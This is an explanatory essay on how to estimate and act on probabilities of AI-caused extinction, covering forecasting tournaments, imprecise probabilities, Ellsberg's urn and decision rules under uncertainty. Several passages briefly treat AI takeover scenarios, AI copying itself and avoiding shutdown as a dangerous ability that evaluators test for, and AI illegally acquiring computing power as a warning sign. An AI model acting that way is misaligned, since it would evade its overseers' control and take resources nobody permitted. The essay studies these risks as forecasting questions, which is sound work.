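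Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers had hoped the groups would converge. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that four months of discussion instead left both sides roughly where they had started. They find this puzzling if the participants were Bayesians weighing evidence, but less puzzling if people look for confirmation when no result will ever prove them wrong. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones.

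Accuracy on the 38 questions also does not show whom to believe about 2100, because it had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk. The specialists were less surprised by AI's progress, but their estimates of its risks may not be more accurate, since someone can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about what it will do to people.

Estimates of tiny probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In a survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. The two versions of the question also included different example probabilities, which may explain some of the difference. One of the Institute's researchers expected the tournament's participants to be less affected, since many had thought about the subject before, but nobody had tested that.

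### Past cases, theory and track record

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that a unique event can have a probability, but they object that published estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too poorly supported to justify governments restricting people's freedom. A forecaster can usually defend an estimate to a sceptic by pointing to past cases, a theory, or her own record, and they argue that none of these can support the extinction estimates.

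The difficulty in using past cases is choosing a reference class, the set of events that count as similar. The psychologist and superforecasting pioneer Philip Tetlock pointed out that Greece's possible exit from the euro, which looked unprecedented in 2015, also belonged with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties and forced changes of currency. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is much help in judging whether anyone will build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) or lose control of it. They accept that the Greek case differs from this one in degree.

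Theory can make up for missing cases, as it does for asteroids. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises. If impacts became ten times rarer with each tenfold rise in energy, and impacts of some modest energy came once a century, impacts 10,000 times as energetic would come about once in a million years. The probability of one in the next century would then be 0.01%. Data from nuclear tests help scientists work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide.

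There is no comparable curve for AI. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* notes that there have been too few deaths from AI to establish a trend, and that a trend would probably give a very low probability of extinction anyway. It would describe today's AI, whereas the fear is about future systems.

The remaining way to earn trust is a good track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, but G never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F would have the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

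Those figures assume that F and G forecast different events, so luck in each set outweighs the tiny difference between them. If both forecast the same events, roughly 100,000 would be enough with the Brier score. Collecting only rare events would be faster still. Someone who gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events expects three to happen, and if her 1% is right, the probability that none happens is only about 5%. So we can detect exaggerated tail risks, but this takes hundreds of forecasts of unlikely events, not just a good record on elections.

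We can't tell from such a record whether skill at forecasting floods and bank failures carries over to forecasting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an accurate election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her record on elections is not a reason to believe that claim.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens, which encourages uncertain forecasters to go high. These are reasons for suspicion, but how somebody came to study a risk doesn't settle how large it is. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why forecasters might go too low, since they think the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions. Hickman (2024), in *A Case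 for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, disagrees with them and argues that probabilities for unique and rare events can also be useful in policy.

### What a quiet year shows

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the numbers lack support that better evidence could in principle provide. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the evidence doesn't determine a value, even for an ideal Bayesian with unlimited computing power. The essay calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks all give nearly the same value on the available evidence. It classifies the probability of a catastrophic asteroid impact as canonical and the probability of an AI catastrophe as only partially identified.

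Suppose the probability of a year without an AI catastrophe is 0.99 under one theory and 0.999 under another, and someone initially considers the theories equally likely. After one year without a catastrophe, the probability of the lower-risk theory rises to 0.999/(0.999 + 0.99), or 50.2%. It rises to 52.3% after ten such years and reaches 95% after about 325.

A thousand quiet years would favour the safer of these two theories by more than 8,000 to 1, so the essay is wrong, for these theories, when it says that even that many quiet years wouldn't override people's priors. It is right when both theories give the same probabilities for the whole period so far. For example, AI might be harmless under one theory until it can outwit people and deadly afterwards, and always harmless under the other. Until AI can outwit people, a quiet year is equally probable under both theories, so it doesn't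 change the odds between them.

Alarming short-term forecasts are easier to test. Someone who considers Christiano's 50% forecast and a 1% forecast for the same three years equally likely to be right should give the 1% forecast a probability of 66% if the event does not happen in that time, provided development continued at the speed he assumed.

If years without a catastrophe don't settle the matter, the probability depends mostly on priors, and the essay discusses where an ideal reasoner would get them. One proposal is to favour shorter theories by halving the prior for every extra binary digit (bit) in the description. But which theory is shorter depends on the language. The essay contrasts Yudkowsky, who sees disaster from an AI with the wrong goals as the natural default, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who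 will otherwise die. Suppose the dangerous theories are 10 bits shorter than the safe ones in a language built on Yudkowsky's concepts and 10 bits longer in one built on Bostrom's. The prior odds on the dangerous theories are then 1,024 to 1 in the first language and 1 to 1,024 in the second. If the probability of catastrophe is 80% under the dangerous theories and 2% under the safe ones, a reasoner using the first language will estimate it at about 80%, and one using the second at about 2%.

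The 10-bit figure is invented, and the essay concedes that no real person's worldview is a formal language. The essay proves that ideal reasoners could continue to disagree widely, but not that sensible people would still disagree that much given the available evidence.

A natural reply is that people have much more evidence than the number of years without the event. If astronomers on a planet that no meteor had ever hit saw an object the size of the Moon heading towards them, they would know enough physics to expect extinction. Similarly, the reply goes, people arguing about AI can draw on a lot of existing knowledge of algorithms, economics and politics.

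The essay accepts the verdict on the meteor but argues that astronomers agree about the mechanics, so each observation of the orbit narrows everyone's estimate. With AI, people disagree about the mechanism itself. If a new model finds many previously unknown security flaws, one person concludes that AI is advancing faster than humans can control it, while another expects the shock to bring regulation and so thinks the risk has fallen.

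Still, everyday evidence does distinguish between theories wherever they predict different things. If one theory gives a test result a probability of 80% and another gives it 40%, observing that result doubles the odds in favour of the first, and five such independent results turn even odds into 32 to 1. Forecasters already treat some ordinary events this way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026 experts estimated the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median was 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. An expert who held both estimates and thought the two scenarios equally likely, and the only ones possible, would start at 6%. Within four years she would move to either 2% or 10% without any catastrophe having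 happened. Christiano also cited ordinary events when he explained what had changed his mind, including the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

One study has tried to measure how much such evidence could settle. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of discussion in 2023 between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 25% to 20% in the worried group and from 0.10% to 0.12% in the sceptical one. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about how long it would take to far surpass people in every relevant field. The median date for AI displacing humans as the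 main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 in the sceptical one. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinctions of large mammals that followed humans' arrival on most continents.

The participants looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between the groups. That is a good deal more than a quiet year would close, but much less than the reply about everyday evidence suggests. The 5% may be an underestimate, because people can't choose questions about evidence nobody has thought of yet.

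The essay similarly recommends that rivals agree beforehand on a warning sign, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing power, and on whether seeing it would raise or lower their estimates of the risk. If they agree only that a catastrophe would have to start that way, they can still draw opposite conclusions when the sign appears.

An honest report of a credence may need more than one number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines a six-sided die with only three faces visible, one with a star and two blank. Between one and four of the six faces could have stars, but someone going by the visible faces would put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. Lohn suggests asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against. The same 25% estimate could come from evidence of strength 0.25 for and 0.75 against,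 or from 0.001 for and 0.003 against, with ignorance making up the rest. Alexander would say that one can simply ask a forecaster how much she knows, but Lohn's scheme has the advantage that people would actually do so.

### When nobody could say whether it happened

A probability for human extinction from AI can lack support or a fixed value even when everyone understands the event. A vaguely defined event is a separate problem, which more data can't fix. For example, some writers define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, but this definition is vague until someone specifies what counts as losing that potential.

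"Permanent" causes a further difficulty even when everything else is precise. The loss is permanent if there is some time after which humanity never recovers. However things look, observers can't rule out a later recovery or a later loss, so they could never see this event happen or fail to happen, though they can see a computer program stop. The non-canonical essay infers that any rule for sorting simulated futures into "doom" and "not doom" after a finite number of steps must sort some of them wrongly. It also proves that reducing the errors requires ever longer definitions, with details that neither computation nor data can supply. People have to choose those details, and they may choose differently.

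This is a strong reason not to expect anyone to calculate or check such a probability, but it doesn't show that the probability doesn't exist. "After some toss, this coin never lands heads again" has the same logical form, and no finite run of tosses could confirm or refute it. Yet if the coin is fair and tossed forever, the statement has probability 0, given the usual extension of the adding-up rule to infinite sums. De Finetti would object to giving it a probability, since nobody could settle a bet on it.

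He would have had trouble with extinction too. "AI will have killed everyone by 2100" is a clear claim, and people alive in 2101 could confirm that it was false. If it were true, nobody would be left to collect on a bet, so a ticket that pays a dollar on extinction is worthless even to someone certain of extinction, and its price can't measure anyone's credence. The claim is still true or false, which is all the belief view requires.

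Researchers can make a catastrophe definite by replacing it with something countable, but they may then be estimating the probability of a different event. The 2023 study counted extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. A takeover in which the economy booms and the AI systems keep some people alive wouldn't count, though Christiano would call it a terrible outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, where users gave a 96% probability to AI matching human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but only because the question defined a match by results in graduate exams, which they think reveal little about AI's effects on the world.

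How much people disagree also depends on the definition. In the 2023 study, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was more than 160 times the sceptics'. For the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the worried group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. For a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, including very low well-being, the medians were 40% and 30%. The 2026 survey asked whether AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave a probability of 62%, and the median superforecaster 70%.

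## Deciding when the probabilities are in doubt

People often have to act before anyone can say which probability is right, as governments must while experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differ more than a hundredfold. The usual way to choose between options is to compare their expected values. An option's expected value is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) describes a bet that wins $50 if it rains and loses $4 if it doesn't. For someone who gives rain a probability of 20%, the bet's expected value is 0.2 × $50 − 0.8 × $4 = $6.80.

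Dollars aren't always the right measure of an outcome. Stark notes that many people would rather have $1 million for certain than a 10% chance of $20 million, though the gamble has twice the expected value. Economists usually respond by measuring outcomes in utility, meaning how much the person values them. With small sums, the choice between dollars and utility hardly matters.

Suppose a flood would ruin the $1,000 of stock that a trader keeps in a shed by a river. For $10 she can rent barriers that would keep out any flood this year. Without them, her expected loss is $1,000 times the probability of a flood, so they are worth renting if that probability is above 1%.

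If she knows only that the probability lies between 2% and 5%, her expected loss without barriers is between $20 and $50. Renting is the better choice at every value in that range, so she doesn't need to settle on one. If the range is 0.1% to 5%, her expected loss is between $1 and $50, and renting is better at some values but not at others.

### Does acting reveal a probability?

One common argument says that she can't avoid choosing a number.

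1. She must either rent the barriers or not, and putting off the decision amounts to not renting.
2. Renting makes sense only if the probability of a flood is at least 1%, and not renting only if it is at most 1%.
3. So whatever she does, she acts on some probability, and she might as well say what it is.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that a range of probabilities always implies a single number, whether or not anyone states it. To find the number, they imagine letting someone choose between two bets for the same prize. She wins the first if a foreign leader loses power this year, and the second if she draws a red marble from an urn of 30 red and 70 black ones. If she prefers the first bet, she gives the leader's fall a probability of at least 30%. The experimenter then changes the mixture until she has no preference, and the share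 of red marbles then gives her probability.

The third step does not follow from the other two. Renting the barriers shows only that the trader treats the probability as at least 1%, which could be 2% or 90%. Even that holds only if she values the stock at $1,000. If the shed also contains an heirloom worth $4,000 to her, she should rent at any probability above 0.2%.

The urn method gives an exact number only for someone who has an exact point at which she would switch bets. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), distinguishes indifference from indecision. An indifferent person has judged two options equally good, while an undecided person has made no such judgement. Improving one option slightly can tell them apart. If the rent fell to $9.99, a trader who had been exactly indifferent would take the barriers, but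 an undecided one would probably stay undecided.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also say that, without further information, a decision-maker should treat a range of probabilities as its midpoint. They compare a range of 40% to 80% to choosing blindly between two urns, one with 40% red marbles and one with 80%. The probability of drawing red is 60% if the two urns are equally likely to be chosen, but we can't tell from a range alone how likely each of its values is.

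If the trader takes the midpoint of 0.1% to 5%, which is 2.55%, she should rent. But a river engineer might describe the same range as a flood every 20 to 1,000 years. If every interval in that range is equally plausible, the average probability is only 0.4%, and the trader should save her $10. This is a practical case of the wine-water paradox. She can escape it by judging which values are more plausible, but then the number comes from that judgement, not from the range or the need to act.

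### Ellsberg's urn and the worst case

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. Roulette involves risk. John Maynard Keynes counted the price of copper twenty years ahead as uncertain, writing that there was "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". Elga gives the example of a man on the street who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag. It is hard to say whether the probability that the next object is toothpaste should be 18%, 54% or 91%.

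People's choices between Ellsberg's two urns, one with a known mixture of colours and one with an unknown mixture, suggested that they prefer known probabilities. Choices in his single-urn version prove that some people can't be using any single probability function. The urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. Each of four bets pays $100 if the marble drawn is a winning colour.

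| Bet | Wins on | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| I | Red | $33.33 |
| II | Blue | $0 to $66.67 |
| III | Red or yellow | $33.33 to $100 |
| IV | Blue or yellow | $66.67 |

Many people prefer I to II and also prefer IV to III. If they are maximising expected value, preferring I to II means they think red is more likely than blue. Yellow wins in both III and IV, so preferring IV to III means they think blue is more likely than red. No probabilities satisfy both conditions.

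Friedman and Zeckhauser regard this as a mistake because they think caution belongs in how people value outcomes, not in how likely they judge them to be. Otherwise, a cautious official would lower her estimate of the chance that a raid will succeed and raise her estimate of the chance of a terrorist attack, so the direction of the adjustment would depend on what she feared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another explanation, that people suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn. Some experiments have also found that the pattern is less common than textbooks suggest.

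In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that makes the pattern reasonable. A person following it finds the lowest expected value that any admissible probability gives each option, then chooses the option for which this value is highest. The lowest expected value is $33.33 for bet I and $0 for bet II, and $33.33 for bet III and $66.67 for bet IV. The person therefore chooses I and IV, as many people do.

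For the trader with a range of 0.1% to 5%, the worst expected loss is $50 without barriers and $10 with them, so under the rule she rents them, and she would do so even if the rent were $49. Only the top of the range matters, so if a single alarmist persuades her to extend it to 20%, she would rent them even at $199.

Ellsberg's own rule is less extreme. Mahtani's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes it as a weighted average of the expected value on a person's best estimate and the worst case, with more weight on the estimate the more confident she is in it. If the trader's best estimate is 0.5% and she weights the two equally, going without barriers counts as a loss of 0.5 × $5 + 0.5 × $50 = $27.50, and she should rent. If she gives the estimate nine-tenths of the weight, the loss is $9.50, and she shouldn't. The rule uses more of what she knows, but it requires both a best estimate and a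 weight from someone who already had trouble settling on a probability.

### Sets of probabilities

Both rules assume that a person's uncertainty can take the form of several probability functions instead of one, an approach called imprecise probability. Mahtani describes the set as a group of people, each with exact credences, who together represent one person's opinions. That person believes whatever they all agree on. If they all think snow in London is more likely on New Year's Day than on Midsummer's Day, so does she, even if she has no exact probability for either.

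The set therefore contains more information than a separate range for each claim. In Ellsberg's urn, blue and yellow each have a range from 0 to 2/3, but they add up to 2/3 in every member of the set, so bet IV has a definite value and bet III doesn't.

Peter Walley argued that beliefs should be indeterminate when there is little evidence. James Joyce, who defends the accuracy argument, holds that indeterminate credences are required, not just permitted, when the evidence doesn't support an exact one. If all you know about a coin is that its chance of heads lies between 0.2 and 0.8, your credence should span that range. If you also know that the coin was drawn at random from a bag in which every coin biased towards heads has a counterpart equally biased towards tails, a credence of exactly 0.5 is acceptable, because you have evidence of symmetry.

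In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton objects that sets of probabilities hide the cases where probability is no longer the right tool, because they preserve the impression that all uncertainty is probabilistic. But a trader who can already say "between 0.1% and 5%" is not completely neutral in Norton's sense, and the range tells her what to do whenever the rent is below $1 or above $50.

Some probabilities in her set favour renting the barriers at prices between those two, and others don't. The most permissive rule allows any choice that is best according to at least one of them, so she may rent the barriers or not. Elga argues that this rule allows foolish choices.

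Consider a gambler with no property by the river who also puts the probability of a flood between 0.1% and 5%. A bookmaker tells her that he will make two offers. He will pay her $15 now if she promises to pay him $1,000 in the event of a flood. Then, whatever she answers, he will sell her a $10 ticket that pays $1,000 in the event of a flood. If she accepts both, the $1,000 payments cancel and she keeps $5. The promise is a good deal if the probability is below 1.5%, and the ticket is a good deal if it is above 1%. Anyone with a single probability will therefore accept at least one offer. But the permissive rule lets the gambler refuse both and end up with nothing, when she knew that she could have had $5 for certain. (Elga's own bets have different stakes.)

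Elga considers several repairs and rejects them all. She could bet according to the midpoint of her range, but if the evidence is too thin to fix an exact probability, it is odd for it to fix an exact betting price. She could narrow her range after each choice, so that refusing the promise leaves her thinking a flood fairly likely, but that would be like becoming confident of rain because she has put on a raincoat. Or refusing the promise could commit her to buying the ticket. But the ticket costs and pays the same for her as for somebody who only ever hears about it, so Elga thinks she may refuse it if that person may.

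This last argument is the most open to question. A woman who has already refused the promise can no longer get her certain $5, so refusing the ticket needn't be her mistake. Her mistake was failing to look ahead when she refused the promise. Accepting both beats refusing both by $5 at every probability in her range, so her set of probabilities rules out refusing both. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga assumes too much about what makes a sequence of choices rational. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, finds that at least one imprecise model satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle.

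Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, avoids the argument by treating an imprecise credence as a vague one. It can be vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald, though he is certainly either bald or not. Similarly, the gambler should accept at least one offer however her credence is made exact, though nothing settles which one.

Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that the worst-case rule escapes his objection. A gambler who follows the rule and looks ahead will see that if she makes the promise, she will also buy the ticket, because the two together guarantee $5, while the promise alone has a worst expected value of −$35. If she refuses the promise, she will refuse the ticket too, since its worst expected value is −$9. So she accepts both. But Elga adds that the worst-case rule can require people to pay to avoid learning something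 relevant.

### When learning widens the range

The philosopher Roger White gave a well-known example of dilation, in which information makes a person's probabilities less exact. Suppose a woman's probability that a museum is open today runs from 10% to 80%. A friend who knows whether it is open paints over both sides of a fair coin, then writes the truth ("open" or "closed") on the heads side and the falsehood on the tails side. He tosses the coin in front of her, and it lands with "open" facing up.

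The coin has landed heads if and only if the museum is open, so she must now have the same credence in both. Before the toss, her credence in heads was exactly 50%. Now each member of her set gives heads the probability it gave to the museum being open, so her credence in heads runs from 10% to 80%. If "closed" had come up, it would run from 20% to 90%. She therefore knew before looking at the coin that either result would replace her 50% with a range.

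Suppose she can buy a ticket for $40 that pays $100 if the coin has landed heads. Before looking, she values the deal at $10. After looking, its worst expected value is −$30 or −$20, so the worst-case rule tells her to refuse. If she can foresee this, she should pay up to $10 more to buy the ticket without looking. This conflicts with the principle that people should always wait for relevant information when it costs them nothing, which Pedersen and Wheeler call Good's Principle in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*.

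Joyce replies that the painted word really is evidence about the coin. If the claim were "you have won the lottery" and that side came up, she would be nearly certain that the coin had landed tails. With the museum she has evidence too, but she doesn't know whether it favours heads or tails. The philosopher Richard Bradley adds that even before the toss, her credence in heads on the supposition that "open" came up ran from 10% to 80%.

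These replies adequately explain the wider range. They don't justify paying $10 to avoid a free look, but that payment results from the worst-case rule. Under the permissive rule, she could look and still buy the ticket.

Another problem with learning is harder to blame on the decision rule. Someone who knows nothing about a coin might include every possible opinion about it in her set. One of these opinions will be as hard to change as that of a person who has already seen the coin land heads once in ten million tosses. After 24 heads in a row, the probability of heads under this opinion is still only about 2.5 in a million, and other opinions are even harder to change. Her range for the next toss therefore stays at 0 to 1, however many heads she sees. To learn anything, she has to exclude some opinions at the start, but using a range was meant to let her avoid that kind of judgement.

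### The Abbottabad estimates

In spring 2011 President Obama's advisers gave him different probabilities that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden said 95%, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most said about 80%, and some said as little as 40% or 30%. Accounts vary a little, and WUSF (2014) gives the team leader's figure as 90% or 95%.

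The fact was already settled, though hidden, and the advisers were working from the same evidence. Morell attributed their differences to past experience. His own included the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons nearly a decade earlier, which had made him wary of partial information.

Obama complained that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and concluded that the odds were about 50–50. Friedman and Zeckhauser think he could have done better. The estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% average 69%. They would have given less weight to the lowest, because it came from a "Red Team" whose job was to question the evidence. A sceptic could equally discount the team leader's estimate, because he had a reason to believe his search had succeeded.

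Averaging is reasonable here only because the advisers shared their evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5% probability that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and goes up to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and goes up to 40%. The average is 35%, but someone who knew both facts should give a higher probability than either analyst. If the two facts are independent pieces of evidence, Bayes' theorem gives 84%.

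In *The Point Of Probabilities*, the economist John Kay rejects their reading of the president. He thinks "50-50" meant that Obama had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not that the probability was 0.5. Obama's remark that he couldn't rely on any greater certainty than a coin flip fits Kay's reading. It also suggests a way to decide without settling on one probability. If the raid was worth ordering at 50%, Obama had no need to decide between 60% and 95%. If the threshold was 40%, only the lowest estimate counted against the raid, and the useful question was whether to believe it. Bin Laden turned out to be there, but that is only weak evidence that the team leader's 95% was the best estimate.

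Friedman and Zeckhauser's most useful proposal is that analysts give one probability and also say how far it might move, which helps a decision maker judge whether to wait. One analyst might say 70% and expect nothing in the next month to take it outside 60% to 80%. Another might say 70% but see a 35% chance of proof that bin Laden was at the compound and a 15% chance of proof that he wasn't. Only the second gives the president much reason to wait, and he had to weigh that against the danger that bin Laden would notice the surveillance.

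The trader can also calculate what it is worth to wait for more information. Suppose she thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%. Without more information, she rents the barriers for $10. If she could learn the true figure from a survey, she would rent them only if it was 5%, and otherwise accept an expected loss of $1. Her expected cost would be $5.50, so the survey is worth up to $4.50 to her.

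A verbal estimate would be less useful to her, because Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that "remote", the lowest of seven terms in American intelligence reports, could mean one in ten or one in a million.

### Choosing without a single probability

Seamus Bradley examined several decision rules for sets of probabilities in his doctoral thesis and reached largely negative conclusions about using them for climate decisions. Planners have other options, but each involves a trade-off.

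Robust planning means choosing an option that does tolerably well across the whole range, even if it is never much better than the others. Suppose the trader can also buy $2 of sandbags, which would save $700 of her stock in a flood.

| Option | Expected loss at 0.1% | Expected loss at 5% | Most it can fall short of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $1 | $50 | $40 |
| Sandbags | $2.30 | $17 | $7 |
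| Barriers | $10 | $10 | $9 |

Under the worst-case rule, the trader chooses the barriers. If she instead wants to limit how far she can fall short of the best option, she chooses the sandbags, which are also the best choice for any probability from about 0.3% to 2.7%. But the answer still depends on where the range ends. If she extends it to 6%, the sandbags can fall $10 short of the best option and the barriers become the safer choice. Robust planning also ignores how plausible each part of the range is. If 5% is a wild guess and 0.1% comes from a long record, the trader is paying for protection that she probably doesn't need.

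Ranking risks takes less knowledge than estimating their probabilities. A trader with a second shed further uphill may be sure that the riverside one is at greater risk, even if she has no idea of either probability. If the stock in each is worth the same, she should protect the riverside shed first. She can't decide from the ranking alone whether to protect the second shed, or even the first. She may also choose wrongly if she follows the ranking when the stakes differ, because a shed with half the risk and three times the stock should come first.

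Stark thinks people are better at ranking risks than at measuring them, so he suggests asking how best to spend a fixed budget. The advantage of this question is that the probability often cancels out. If the trader can spend $10 on either flood barriers that save all her stock or a pump that saves $600 of it, the barriers are better however likely a flood is.

The probability doesn't cancel when the options deal with different dangers. Suppose $10 would also buy a sprinkler that saves half the stock in a fire. The barriers are better if a flood is more than half as likely as a fire, so she needs to compare the two risks, but she doesn't need a figure for either. Without those figures, though, she can't tell whether $10 was the right amount to set aside. If floods come once in 10,000 years, even the best $10 of flood protection wastes about $9.90.
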